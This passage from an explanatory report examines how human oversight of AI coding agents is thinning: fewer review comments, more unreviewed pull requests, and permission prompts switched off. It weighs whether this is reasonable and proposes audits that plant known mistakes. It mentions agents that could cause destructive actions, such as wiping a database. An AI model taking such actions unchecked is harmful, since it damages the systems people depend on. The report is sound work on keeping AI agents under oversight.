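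*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with signs of AI use as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without such signs. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level, so they may be giving about as much attention as before, but over more code. This comparison is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups of pull requests.

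Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. But the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor, so it probably came from a few people who submitted a lot of code. Accounts that submitted at least 300 pull requests in a quarter got the least scrutiny, with humans reviewing fewer than 30% of their changes.

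### Misplaced confidence or a reasonable response

Checking agents less can be sensible as they improve, because they need fewer corrections. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it, while the average number of times staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Skipping permission prompts can be reasonable. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes five seconds of a developer's time, worth about 8 cents at $60 an hour. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause $1,000 of damage, careful reading saves an average of 10 cents a prompt, barely more than the time is worth. A glance that catches 14% of dangerous commands saves only 1.4 cents, probably less than the interruption costs. Developers who turn off prompts they were not reading therefore lose little protection.

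However, the same calculation gives $10 a prompt if the agent could destroy a database worth $100,000. A clean record is evidence of how often an agent fails, not of how much damage a failure would do. People who get used to approving commands in a test project may carry the habit over to a system that customers depend on. Anthropic found that 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, but didn't report how many of those could have done serious damage, so it's unclear how much of this behaviour is reckless.

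The company that He and colleagues studied had to place much more trust in code that no human had reviewed. For every 100 pull requests it handled before the increase, it handled 310 in the same length of time afterwards, and the number without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. For the number of faults in this code to stay the same, the changes would have to contain faults only a ninth as often, or automated reviewers would have to catch most of the faults. Either is possible, particularly if the company let only simple changes skip human review. The share of changes that were reverted stayed stable, but that measure is too crude to confirm either explanation.

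A company could find out by having experienced developers inspect a random selection of unreviewed changes in depth. It could also plant known mistakes, as Anthropic did, to measure how many its reviewers miss. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The company could avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers afterwards which mistakes it had planted.

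Such tests would also give reviewers practice. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Many developers who now review agents' code learned to spot faults by writing and repairing code themselves. If their successors mostly approve what agents write, they may be worse at spotting agents' mistakes, even if they inspect every line.
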